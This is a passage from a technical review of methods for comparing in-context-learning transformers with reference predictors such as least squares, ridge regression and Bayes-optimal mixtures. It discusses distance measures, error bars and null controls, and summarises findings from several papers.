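$$\big|\sqrt{R(f)}-\sqrt{R(g)}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{SPD}(f,g)}\;\le\;\sqrt{R(f)}+\sqrt{R(g)}.$$

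When two predictors have the same excess risk, their mean squared difference can be anything from zero to four times that risk, and the example reaches the upper limit. The range is tiny when both predictors are nearly optimal and grows as they get worse. With 20 dimensions and ten noiseless examples, the best single gradient step has an error of 13.5 against an optimum of 10, so its excess risk is 3.5. The mean squared difference between its predictions and those of a network with the same error could be as much as 14, while the variance of the labels is only 20. Matching error curves are therefore weak evidence that a shallow network computes a gradient step.

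### Comparing weight vectors and gradients

Once the context is fixed, a regression reference such as ridge is a linear function of the query. A network need not be, but one can find the linear function closest to it. Akyürek and colleagues hold a context fixed, record the network's answers to many queries $x'_j$, and fit

$$\tilde w_f=\arg\min_w\sum_j\big(f(C,x'_j)-w^\top x'_j\big)^2 .$$

The implied-weight difference is the expected value of $\lVert\tilde w_f-\hat w_g\rVert^2$ over contexts, where $\hat w_g$ is the reference's own weight vector. The fit needs many more queries than dimensions; otherwise, chance variation in the queries will distort the weights.

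For standard normal queries this measure has a simple relation to the previous one. Write the network's answer as $\tilde w_f^\top x+r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is what the best linear fit leaves over. This remainder is uncorrelated with $x$, so for a linear reference

$$\mathrm{SPD}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde w_f-\hat w_g\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)^2\big].$$

The squared prediction difference minus the implied-weight difference measures how far the network is from any linear rule. The implied weights alone don't capture this distance, since a network that added 0.5 to every correct answer would still have perfect fitted weights. The two measures also count errors differently when the queries vary much more in some directions than in others. A wrong weight in a direction where the queries barely vary has little effect on the predictions but counts in full in the weight comparison.

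Another way to recover the weights is to take the gradient of the output with respect to the query, because the gradient of a linear rule is its weight vector. Garg and colleagues compute the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the minimum-norm solution. von Oswald and colleagues report the size of the prediction difference, the cosine between the network's gradient and the reference's, and the length of the difference between those gradients. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) uses the same three measures for classification, averaging the gradient comparisons over the classes.

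A gradient describes the network only near one query, and a cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors it compares. The worked prompt from the previous section, with input $(1,1)$, label 2 and query $(1,0)$, shows how much information these measures can miss. The table compares each reference with ridge regression at $\lambda=0.25$.

| Compared with ridge | Squared prediction difference at the query | Squared weight difference | Cosine between gradients |
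|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | 0.012 | 0.025 | 1 |
| One gradient step, size 0.25 | 0.151 | 0.302 | 1 |
| Finite-task Bayes predictor | 0.762 | 1.354 | 0.75 |

Least squares and the gradient step both have a cosine similarity of 1 with ridge regression, even though the gradient step's prediction is only slightly more than half as large. Their directions must agree because, with a single example, all three methods return a multiple of the input. Comparing predictions at a single query can also be misleading, because all three methods predict 0 at $(1,-1)$.

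Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, use two measures, both cosines. One compares the predictors' implied weights, and the other compares lists of their errors at successive context lengths. Both lists contain the same unavoidable error, which pushes their cosine towards 1. In the earlier example of predictors that miss the optimum by +0.1 and −0.1, an unavoidable error with variance 1 gives a cosine of about 0.98, even though the predictors depart from the optimum in exactly opposite directions. Fu and colleagues mostly use noiseless labels, so the unavoidable error comes from contexts with fewer examples than dimensions. Those early errors are much larger than the later ones and largely determine the cosine. It is better to report a cosine alongside a measure that depends on scale.

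### When the output is a probability distribution

Some networks output a whole distribution $q(y\mid C,x_\star)$, and their loss is $-\log q(y)$. Let $p$ be the exact Bayesian predictive distribution. The log-loss gap is the network's expected loss minus that of $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid C,x_\star)-\log q(y\mid C,x_\star)\big].$$

In a matched test, the label for a given context and query follows $p$. The average over labels is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by definition:

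$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\int p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy .$$

The KL divergence between the reference's predictive distribution and the network's is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the network. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves that the excess log loss equals the expected KL divergence under any distribution of tasks, provided that the reference uses that distribution as its prior.

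As with squared error, it is essential that the test parameters come from the training prior. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) first defines the gap as a difference in log loss, then shows that it becomes a KL divergence when this condition holds. Some of the paper's tests instead fix a few parameters at chosen values while the reference still averages over the whole prior, so the gap can be negative.

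If $p$ and $q$ are both normal with variance $s^2$, the divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by $2s^2$, so the log-loss gap is the squared prediction difference scaled by the noise variance. The log-loss gap gives more information when the variances differ. If the means agree but $q$ has twice the correct variance, the squared prediction difference is zero while $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ is 0.097 nats, or 0.14 bits.

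Swapping the two distributions changes that figure to 0.153 nats, and only the first order equals the gap in loss. Averaging can also make the divergence differ from the gap in loss. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trains networks on sequences from a finite list of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. It compares a network with each reference by averaging the KL divergence over all positions in the sequence, giving equal weight to chains from the list and new ones. This average is a sensible measure of similarity, but it is not the network's excess loss over any one reference, because no single prior here is correct for each half taken separately.

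If the reference is approximate, its error also contributes to the divergence. Hülskamp and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons an MCMC reference did worse than the network being evaluated, so the distances partly measured the reference's own error.

### How far apart the references are

Whether a distance of 0.01 is small depends on how far apart the competing references are. Take one-dimensional regression where every input is +1 or −1. After $n$ examples $X^\top X=n$, so

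$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\hat w_{\text{least squares}} .$$

The gap between the two, relative to the least-squares answer, is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.25$ its square falls quickly:

| Examples | Squared relative gap between ridge and least squares |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0059 |
| 16 | 0.00024 |

If a squared relative difference below 0.01 counts as a match, ridge regression and least squares match each other from the third example on. A network that matches one of them at $n=16$ will therefore match the other or come very close, so the result gives no reason to describe the network as doing one rather than the other.

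By the triangle inequality, the network must be nearer to reference A than to reference B if its squared distance from A is less than a quarter of the squared distance between A and B. Here that threshold is 0.01 for a context of one example and 0.00006 for a context of sixteen. Papers should therefore report the distance between the references alongside the network's distance to each, separately for each context length. All of these numbers come from predictions the experimenter has already computed.

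One of the references Gibson and colleagues used predicts the next state from how often each state has occurred so far. Another uses the same frequencies to infer which of the training chains produced the sequence. When there were many training chains, networks early in training looked similar to both references. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to both references being close to the uniform distribution, and therefore to each other.

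Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, build the yardstick into the measure. For a network $h$, a reference $M$ that assumes the finite list of training tasks and a reference $G$ that assumes the full distribution behind the list, they compute

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ is a Euclidean distance or a KL divergence averaged over both orders. The result is 0 if the network equals $G$ and 1 if it equals $M$. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous, since the network may be halfway between the references or equally far from both and close to neither. The ratio also becomes unstable when the references nearly coincide. Wurgaft and colleagues plot absolute distances as well, and for two of their three tasks they scale the plot by the error of a baseline that always outputs the mean of the task distribution.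 With these additions a reader can tell the two meanings of 0.5 apart.

### Dimension, context length and the axis

With standard normal weights and inputs, the noiseless label has variance $d$, so raw errors grow with the dimension. Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by $d$, so that always predicting zero scores 1 in any dimension. In 20 dimensions, a normalised difference of 0.01 is then a raw difference of 0.2. The division would be a mistake when the weights have variance $1/d$, because the labels then already have variance 1. When the loss is normalised, the noise variance it is compared with should also be divided by $d$. In the main setup of Raventós and colleagues, which has eight dimensions, a noise variance of 0.25 becomes 0.031.

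Raventós and colleagues also average the squared difference over all 16 context lengths:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k)-g(S_k)\big)^2\right],$$

where $S_k$ contains the $k$-th input and the $k-1$ examples before it. A single number like this is convenient for comparing hundreds of training runs, but it can hide a disagreement at one context length. In the one-dimensional example, the squared relative gap averages 0.0044 over contexts of 1 to 16 examples. That is below the tolerance of 0.01, even though the gap at one example is four times the tolerance and accounts for more than half of the total.

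The opposite problem arises with noisy labels when the number of examples is close to the dimension. The context inputs then barely determine the weights along some direction, so least squares turns small amounts of noise into huge errors. For normal inputs, its expected squared error is infinite when there is at least one example and the number of examples is within one of the dimension. Its expected distance from any sensible network is then infinite too. A sample average will still be finite, but a few extreme prompts will determine it, and it will not converge as the sample grows. Reporting medians or separate values for each length avoids the problem.

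The context lengths at which a network deviates from the reference also depend on how often each length occurs in training. Hülskamp and colleagues trained networks on classification problems of varying size. The networks deviated mainly on small contexts when all sizes were equally common in training, but the deviations appeared on large contexts when training favoured small ones. Two papers that test the same network on different mixtures of sizes can therefore report different average distances.

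The choice of axis matters for similar reasons. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, squared differences of 0.01 and 0.0001 both look like zero. A logarithmic axis separates them, but it gives just as much space to the step from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$, which hardly matters if the noise variance is 0.25. Plotting the total loss on a logarithmic axis doesn't help much when noise makes up most of the loss. Excess risk is better to plot, but sampling error can make an estimate negative, and a logarithmic plot then omits the point without warning.

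### Error bars and training runs

Garg and colleagues average over 1,280 prompts and give 90% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap trials. In each trial they redraw the sample of prompts with replacement and recompute the average. If the individual errors are roughly normal, the average squared error from 1,280 prompts has a standard error of about 4% of its value. This is precise enough to tell a good network from a poor one, but far too imprecise to measure a small excess risk.

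Using the same prompts for both predictors helps a great deal. Suppose labels vary around the Bayes-optimal prediction with variance 1, and the network's departures from that prediction are normal with standard deviation 0.1. The true excess risk is then 0.01. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.001, one needs:

- about four million prompts for each predictor if they are tested on separate prompts and one subtracts the average losses
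- about 40,000 prompts if both answer the same prompts and one averages the difference in loss
- about 200 prompts if one averages the squared prediction difference.

The second method works better than the first because most of the label's variation cancels within each pair. The third does not use the label, but it estimates excess risk only in a matched test with an exact optimum. It is therefore sensible to run the second method as well and check that the two agree.

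Feder and Urbanke pair their predictors by taking the difference between them within each test sequence before averaging, and they compute the standard error across sequences. The sequence is the right unit because predictions at different positions share hidden parameters and much of their context. Treating 40 predictions from one prompt as 40 independent observations would usually make the error bars too narrow.

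None of these error bars cover the variation between training runs. A network trained from another random starting point may differ from the first by far more than the sampling error, and testing on more prompts won't reveal that difference. Von Oswald and colleagues average over 10,000 test tasks and repeat training with five random seeds. Feder and Urbanke show two runs for many comparisons and only one for some baselines. Two runs can reveal a large instability, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread.

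Agreement between runs is not evidence that they are right. For $S$ runs with predictions $f_s$ and average prediction $\bar f$,

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s-m)^2=(\bar f-m)^2+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s-\bar f)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the error that the runs share, and the second is their disagreement. Averaging the predictions of two runs that miss the optimum by +0.1 and −0.1 removes the error, but if both miss by +0.1, averaging leaves it unchanged. Hülskamp and colleagues derive the same split for log loss and note that disagreement between runs gives no information about the shared error. They study networks for real tabular data, where the exact reference is usually unavailable and the shared error cannot be measured. In linear regression the optimum is available, so one can report both parts.

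### Null controls

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a comparison score from something that clearly lacks the property being tested. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) examines a case where the original control was too weak. Dai and colleagues had argued that examples in the prompt change a language model's internal states much as fine-tuning (further training by gradient descent) on those examples would. They measured the cosine similarity between the two changes and compared it with the cosine similarity for random vectors, which was close to zero.

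Deutch and colleagues found that this measure can make unrelated changes look similar, because Dai and colleagues scaled each internal state to length 1 before subtracting the state without examples. Suppose the state without examples is $z$, and the prompt and the fine-tuning each add an unrelated random vector $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. Both new states are then about twice as long as $z$. After scaling, both changes contain the term $-z/(2\|z\|)$, so the cosine between them is about 1/4. Without scaling, it would be about zero. For real fine-tuning, dropping the scaling lowered the average similarity over six language tasks from 0.187 to 0.102.

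They then ran the comparison on untrained language models. Such models cannot learn from examples in the prompt, so any similarity must come from the architecture or the measure. Over the five tasks, the corrected similarity of internal states averages 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. Their second measure, which compares changes in attention weights, supports this less clearly, averaging 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one. Most of that difference comes from a single task, and the untrained model is slightly ahead on two others. The results undermine the original evidence, but each score rests on three seeds, and the results don't show that trained and untrained models behave alike in every respect.

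The finding does not carry over directly to regression, because Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights, while the regression papers mean gradient descent on a small linear model fitted to the context. Deutch and colleagues stress this difference. But weak controls are just as possible in regression. With standard normal weights and inputs, no noise and $k\le d$ examples, the average squared least-squares prediction is $k$, so a rule that always answers zero has a normalised squared difference of $k/d$ from least squares. With one example in 100 dimensions that is 0.01, so a network that answered zero whatever its prompt would meet a tolerance of 0.01.

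The zero rule needs no computation and belongs in every plot. An untrained network with the same architecture is a useful second control, particularly for cosines and measures of internal states, where the architecture alone may produce some similarity. A third control is to shuffle the labels within each context before computing the reference, while still giving the network the original prompt. If the distance barely changes, the measure is not detecting whether the network uses the pairing of inputs and labels.

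A good control can also be a competent predictor that lacks one ability. Some of Feder and Urbanke's sequences combine two independent Markov chains, with a hidden code that turns each pair of states into one symbol. They plot the full Bayesian reference alongside a second one that treats the symbols as a single ordinary Markov chain. Both references learn from the context, but only the first uses the hidden pairs. A network must outperform the second before its closeness to the first counts as evidence that it has found the structure.

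## What comparisons on ordinary prompts found

When test prompts match the training distribution, a large enough transformer trained on noiseless linear regression predicts almost the same values as least squares. Networks trained on noisy labels follow ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, and networks trained on several task families come close to the Bayes-optimal mixture. Small networks match these methods less closely, and large ones still have a small error that matters more as contexts get longer.

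### Least squares in 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer network on new 20-dimensional tasks with noiseless labels. Its squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares is exact from 20 examples on, so these numbers are also the network's excess risk and the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares. Its typical error was 14% of the labels' standard deviation after 20 examples and 2.5% after 40.

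Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 weights, and they often barely constrain some combination of the weights, so small inaccuracies grow into large ones. Ridge regression with a small fixed penalty has the same weakness, but it cannot account for both of the network's errors. The penalty that gives an error of 0.02 after 20 examples gives less than 0.00001 after 40, where the network's error is 0.0006.

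The network clearly does better than one of the cruder baselines, which averages the products $y_ix_i$ and so amounts to a gradient step of size 1. This baseline's expected normalised error is $21/k$, so after 20 examples it does slightly worse than always predicting zero, and after 40 its error is still 0.53.

With fewer than 20 examples, the network's error curve stays close to that of least squares. Garg and colleagues also fixed a context and moved the query along a random line. The outputs followed the minimum-norm solution when the query was roughly the length of a training input. Averaged over 1,280 prompts, the gradient of the output pointed almost exactly along the minimum-norm weight vector.

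These results depend on successful training. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the error grew with the dimension and shrank with the size of the network. In 50 dimensions, the loss barely changed in 500,000 steps unless training began with short prompts in five dimensions and added a dimension every 2,000 steps. If a network fails to match least squares, the cause may therefore be an unsuitable training schedule rather than too few layers.

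### Could the network have memorised the tasks?

A prompt with 40 examples in 20 dimensions contains 800 input numbers, so the network has almost no chance of meeting a near copy of a training prompt. It might still have stored the 32 million weight vectors used to generate its training prompts. In simulations, Garg and colleagues found that recalling the stored vector closest to the new task's true vector would give an average normalised error of 0.216, 360 times the network's error after 40 examples. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, and it did almost as well as the original, even though recalling the closest of those vectors would give an error of 0.505.

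The test favours memorisation because it picks the best stored vector using the true answer, which the network never receives. However, it covers only recall of a single vector. A weighted combination of stored vectors can come closer than any one of them, and 20 linearly independent vectors are enough to build any task exactly. But a network would have to solve the regression problem to find the coefficients from the examples.

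### Which exact fit, and which penalty

Akyürek and colleagues used eight-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They searched over depth, width and number of attention heads, and the network with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers. They compared its predictions with those of nearest-neighbour averages, one gradient step, a single pass of gradient descent through the examples, ridge regression and least squares. The normalised squared difference between the network's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost every context length. The other algorithms matched the network considerably less well.

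Contexts with fewer than eight examples are the informative ones, because many weight vectors fit them exactly. In these contexts, the network's predictions agreed with those of the shortest such vector, which is also the posterior mean under this task prior.

What a difference below 0.01 rules out depends on the context length. On the same normalised scale, ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ differs from least squares by about 0.003 after one example and by roughly 0.2 after eight. A difference from least squares below 0.01 therefore rules out this ridge regression after eight examples but not after one.

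With noisy labels, the ridge penalty that best fit the network's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one for every combination of noise and prior variance. Akyürek and colleagues made this comparison using contexts with fewer examples than dimensions. They tried only a limited set of penalties, so the network's effective penalty is known only approximately.

*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) confirmed this more recently, with an ordinary transformer that came within about 1% of Bayes-optimal ridge regression in 25 dimensions. The paper's own model, a one-layer network whose units communicate in pulses, fell about 17% short in tests with 10 to 40 dimensions and twice as many examples as dimensions. The paper attributes this gap to the model building its estimate incrementally, while ridge regression uses all the examples at once.

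### Networks that beat a textbook method

A transformer can also beat ridge regression, which may seem to contradict the Bayesian account. Lu and Yu (2025), in *Transformer learns the cross-task prior and regularization for in-context learning*, studied tasks where each context has fewer examples than dimensions and the task vectors vary along only a few directions. Their simplified transformer, built to output the weight vector itself, beat both ridge regression with a penalty tuned separately for each context and a two-stage method that first estimates the prior from the training data.

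Ordinary ridge regression treats all directions alike, so it is the wrong reference when tasks vary along only a few. Suppose the tasks vary along two of 20 directions and the labels have no noise. With five examples, a predictor restricted to those two directions recovers the weights exactly, while minimum-norm least squares recovers on average only a quarter of the weight vector's squared length. Lu and Yu therefore include a statistically optimal oracle ridge estimator that uses the true prior and noise level. Their network's error scaled with the noise and with the ratio of task directions to examples in the same way as the oracle's.

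Garg and colleagues report similar comparisons with methods that are good but not optimal. On 20-dimensional tasks with three non-zero weights, the network had errors of 0.58 after five examples and 0.09 after ten. Lasso, a version of least squares whose penalty favours few non-zero weights, had errors of 0.62 and 0.08. Despite these nearly equal errors, the network and Lasso may make different predictions, since neither is necessarily optimal. On small decision trees with 100 examples, the network's error was 0.12, compared with 0.31 for the best conventional method they tried, which shows that the network makes good use of its training prior.

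### Depth, and why "nearest" is weaker than "close"

Akyürek and colleagues repeated the noiseless experiment with networks of different depths, choosing the best width for each. Of their reference algorithms, one gradient step was closest to the one-layer networks, though they note that it still did not approximate them well. Ridge regression was closest to networks with two to four layers, and least squares was closest to those with eight or more. They call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions".

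One reference is always nearest, even if it fits poorly. Suppose a network's squared distance is 0.30 from a gradient step, 0.35 from ridge regression and 0.45 from least squares. The gradient step is nearest, but the network resembles none of the three, and an untested fourth reference might be at 0.01. Retuning the step size or the ridge penalty can also change the ranking.

The match with ridge regression in the middle stage, at two to four layers, also needs caution. Ridge regression is not optimal for noiseless labels, so these networks are at best approximating an inferior rule. Gradient descent stopped after a few steps can give similar predictions because it also shrinks the directions that the examples determine weakly. If a network's answers improve steadily with depth, they may well pass closer to ridge regression than to either extreme, whatever the network computes. The match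 with least squares at eight or more layers is better supported because the distance itself is small.

In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study simplified transformers and fix the total amount of information that the layers can pass between examples. For a Gaussian prior, one wide layer is then as good as several narrow ones, because the posterior covariance doesn't depend on the observed values. What a later layer should extract therefore doesn't depend on what an early layer computes.

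The two results are compatible. Raj and Reddy's theory assumes unlimited examples, with noise scaled up so that the task stays uncertain. Chance correlations between the inputs then average out, and a single weighted sum of the labels is enough to make the prediction. Akyürek and colleagues compared networks on contexts of fewer than eight examples, where those correlations are large and a good predictor has to correct for them.

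Raj and Reddy also construct a prior for which depth does help. Each task corresponds to a path through a binary tree, and each junction on the path contributes one coordinate to the weight vector. A deep network can read the first coordinate, infer which branch the path follows, and then read only the coordinates on that branch. Their trained networks followed this strategy. The number of layers a network needs to match the Bayes-optimal predictor therefore depends on both the prior and the context length.

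### Mixtures of task families

Mixtures are a harder test than a single Gaussian prior. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal trained a 12-layer transformer on ten-dimensional tasks from two equally likely families. The first weight is exactly 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights are standard normal in both.

Suppose the first example has a first input of 1, the squares of its other inputs sum to 9, and its label is 3. Bayes' rule gives the positive family a probability of 0.88, so the posterior mean of the first weight is $3\times(0.88-0.12)\approx 2.3$. A predictor that chose a family before solving the regression would use 3.

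The network's errors and the weight vectors implied by its answers almost exactly matched those of the Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture. After ten examples, the network, the mixture predictor and the predictor for the correct family all reached zero error, while the predictor for the wrong family kept getting worse. Panwar and colleagues conclude that the network need not recognise the task as a separate step before solving it. This holds for the network's outputs, but internally it could still compute one answer per family and then average them.

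Another experiment tested whether the network has biases that the training data do not explain. The tasks were sums of sine and cosine waves with up to ten frequencies. When every task could use all ten, the network's predictions after two examples were not biased towards any of them. In a second version, the tasks came from ten families. The first family used only the lowest frequency, and each later family added the next one. Low frequencies therefore occurred in most of the families, and the network's predictions were biased towards them. Training that favoured high frequencies reversed the bias.

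*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) derives the optimal rule for a related mixture, in which a task has either $d$ weights or only $d/2$. With noiseless labels, the rule averages the two least-squares fits, weighting each by the posterior probability of its family. With up to $d/2$ examples, either family can fit the labels. With more, labels from the larger family almost never fit the smaller one exactly, so an exact fit is strong evidence that the task has only $d/2$ weights. A preference for simple rules can therefore follow from Bayes' rule alone.

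Wakayama and Suzuki ran a more recent test against exact references. Their tasks have five inputs, and the label is a weighted sum of either the inputs or their hyperbolic tangents. The weights centre on 3 in the first family and −3 in the second. After training on 12.8 million prompts, a 12-layer network had an average squared difference from the mixture predictor of less than 0.01 over 1,000 test prompts. Within three or four examples, it also performed as well as an oracle given the correct family. In separate runs with far less training, the difference from the mixture predictor generally fell as they increased the number or length of the training prompts.

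They then added a third family and varied the noise. The table gives the mean squared errors at the lowest and highest noise levels.

| Noise standard deviation | Examples | Network | Bayes-optimal mixture | Oracle | Network minus mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 | 1.51 |
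| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 | 0.021 |

The network's error falls steeply, as the mixture's does, but is higher in every row and also at the intermediate noise level. With five examples and little noise, the gap is only 0.047, but that is 43% of the optimal error. The individual figures are rough. After one example, the mixture's measured error is slightly lower at a noise level of 0.5 than at 0.3, but more noise cannot improve an optimal predictor, so sampling error must be at least a few tenths in those rows.

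### The cost of a small excess

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, ask how many more examples a network needs than the Bayes-optimal predictor to reach the same error. Their tasks are again sums of waves, with an unknown number of frequencies and noisy labels. They trained a separate network for each of several combinations of noise and weight variance, using contexts of up to 50 examples, and tested it with up to 100.

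The networks needed at most about 10% more examples than the optimal predictor to reach modest accuracy, and about 45% more to reach the highest accuracy they could. This percentage grew because the squared difference between their predictions and the optimal ones stopped falling after a few examples. Suppose the optimal predictor's avoidable error after $k$ examples is $1/k$ and a network adds a constant 0.003. To reach an error of 0.1, the optimal predictor needs 10 examples and the network needs 10.3. To reach 0.01, they need 100 and 143.

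The inefficiency appeared before the context reached 50 examples, so testing beyond the training length doesn't fully explain it. Simple rules that select a single number of frequencies did worse than the networks in short contexts but better in long ones.

Joo and Klabjan's theorem assumes that the excess risk stays above some positive constant and derives the growing inefficiency from that, so it doesn't establish their claim that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Experiments would have to show whether larger networks or longer training could keep lowering that constant. Wakayama and Suzuki saw improvement with more training, which suggests that at least part of the excess is avoidable.

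### Departures from the training prior

Panwar and colleagues found a different kind of departure from Bayes-optimal prediction when they trained on a limited list of task families. In one experiment, the label is a weighted sum of ten products of pairs of inputs, chosen from 55 possible products. Each choice of ten defines a family, giving about 29 billion possible families, and training used between 10 and 5,000 of them. With few training families, the network did badly on new ones. With more, it did about equally well on new and training families, but its accuracy on the training families fell, whereas a Bayes-optimal predictor for the training prior would have kept using the list to predict.

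Panwar and colleagues did not compute the Bayes-optimal predictor on the full distribution exactly, because that would have taken too much computation. They used a transformer trained on all possible families as a stand-in. For noisy linear regression in eight dimensions, exact references were available. Networks trained on between 128 and 2,048 tasks first learned to match ridge regression on new tasks, then drifted towards the finite-task Bayes predictor as training continued, which they call "forgetting". Whether a network is closer to ridge regression or to the finite-task Bayes predictor can therefore depend on when training stops.

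They also hypothesize that, for the small networks that resemble gradient descent, gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian prediction that these networks can compute. That would fit the depth results, but they did not compare gradient descent with other approximations that need a similar amount of computation.

### What matched tests cannot separate

When labels are noiseless and there are at least as many independent examples as dimensions, every method that fits the examples exactly gives the same answer. The 40-example result of Garg and colleagues therefore shows that the network recovers the weights accurately, but not which fit it would choose if several were possible. That can be tested with contexts that have fewer examples than dimensions. Similarly, in mixtures, averaging over families and selecting one give noticeably different predictions only during the first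 few examples, because the posterior soon puts nearly all its weight on a single family.

Even perfect agreement on ordinary prompts is little evidence of agreement on rare ones. For example, a network could compute least squares exactly, except that it never outputs a number beyond ±25. On the 20-dimensional task with 40 examples, this cap would affect about two prompts in a million, so a test with 1,280 prompts would almost certainly miss it. But multiplying all the labels by ten would make most of the network's answers wrong.

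If training used a short list of weight vectors, the matched test draws from the same list, so a network that has learned only those tasks can score perfectly.

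## Telling two Bayesian references apart by varying the number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of tasks to find out whether a network had learned regression or only its training tasks. They then tested each network on its training tasks, with fresh inputs and noise, and on tasks it had not been trained on.

### The design

The training tasks are $M$ weight vectors drawn from an eight-dimensional standard normal distribution and kept fixed throughout training. Each training prompt uses one of these vectors, with 16 inputs and noise variance 0.25. The finite-task Bayes predictor is optimal for these $M$ tasks, while ridge regression with $\lambda=0.25$ is optimal for new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution.

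The two references differ even for long lists of examples. About three examples provide enough information to identify the right task vector among 64, and eight or nine provide enough among 32,768. After that, the finite-task predictor's estimate of the task is almost exact, while ridge regression still makes errors because of the label noise.

Comparing each network's predictions with those of both references, on listed tasks and on new tasks, gives four squared differences. On each kind of task, the squared difference from the reference that is optimal for that kind is also the network's excess risk.

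The standard network has eight layers and trains on 128 million prompts, however many tasks are on the list. A network trained on 64 tasks therefore gets two million prompts per task, and one trained on 32,768 tasks gets about 3,900. The longest list has $2^{20}$ tasks, roughly a million.

### What happened as the list grew

With up to about $2^6$ training tasks, the networks' errors closely followed those of the finite-task predictor. The networks were nearly optimal on training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, their errors moved towards those of ridge regression on both kinds of task. The networks then did much better than the finite-task predictor on new tasks, but no longer reached the lowest possible training loss.

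This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by training the networks on more prompts from the same lists. With lists of $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra training moved the networks away from ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on listed and new tasks alike, even though the finite-task predictor minimises the training loss. The threshold therefore lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks.

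The threshold stayed the same with larger batches and with more training steps, and networks trained on the same total number of prompts behaved alike. From experiments with at most four times the standard amount of data, the paper extrapolates that the change would become a sharp phase transition with unlimited prompts per task.

The threshold rose to about $2^{15}$ tasks in 16 dimensions and $2^{16}$ in 32. It doubled each time the dimension doubled, but three rough estimates are weak evidence that it grows linearly. The finite-task predictor scales far worse with dimension. With $2^{20}$ tasks, its distance from ridge regression on new tasks grew substantially between 8 and 32 dimensions, while the network's hardly changed.

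Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, consistently lowered the threshold. But beyond the threshold, networks trained with stronger decay matched ridge regression less closely. Increasing the embedding size from 128 to 1,024 had no visible effect on the threshold. Raventós and colleagues therefore suspect that some implicit bias in the training process, more than limited capacity, keeps networks from specialising in their lists of training tasks.

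### New tasks between old ones

A network might do well on new tasks simply because a long list contains something similar to each of them. To examine this, Raventós and colleagues built tasks along a path between two listed vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$:

$$w_\alpha=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert+\lVert w_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j}{\lVert\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j\rVert},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

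The second factor sets the direction and the first sets the length. Without this rescaling, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length would be about 30% shorter than either, so the tasks in the middle would have smaller labels.

With 32 training tasks, the network matched the finite-task predictor along the whole path, and both did badly in the middle. With 1,024, it beat that predictor in the middle but was still worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression even in the middle, where the finite-task predictor still failed.

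The smoothed finite-task predictor models a network that remembers its training tasks imprecisely, by replacing each task vector in the list with a Gaussian centered on it. From $2^{13}$ training tasks on, the networks outperformed this predictor on new tasks, even at the Gaussian width that worked best for those tasks. Imprecise memory of this kind therefore can't account for the networks' performance. The test used Gaussians of equal width in every direction, so it doesn't rule out other priors that combine the list with a broader distribution.

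### What "non-Bayesian" means

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour beyond the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the optimal predictor for the training distribution. In Wakayama and Suzuki's terms, these networks have a positive Bayes gap when the prior is the training list. But ridge regression is itself Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian prior, and the same networks have almost no gap on new Gaussian tasks. The experiment shows that the training list was not the prior behind their predictions, but Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior could still describe them well.

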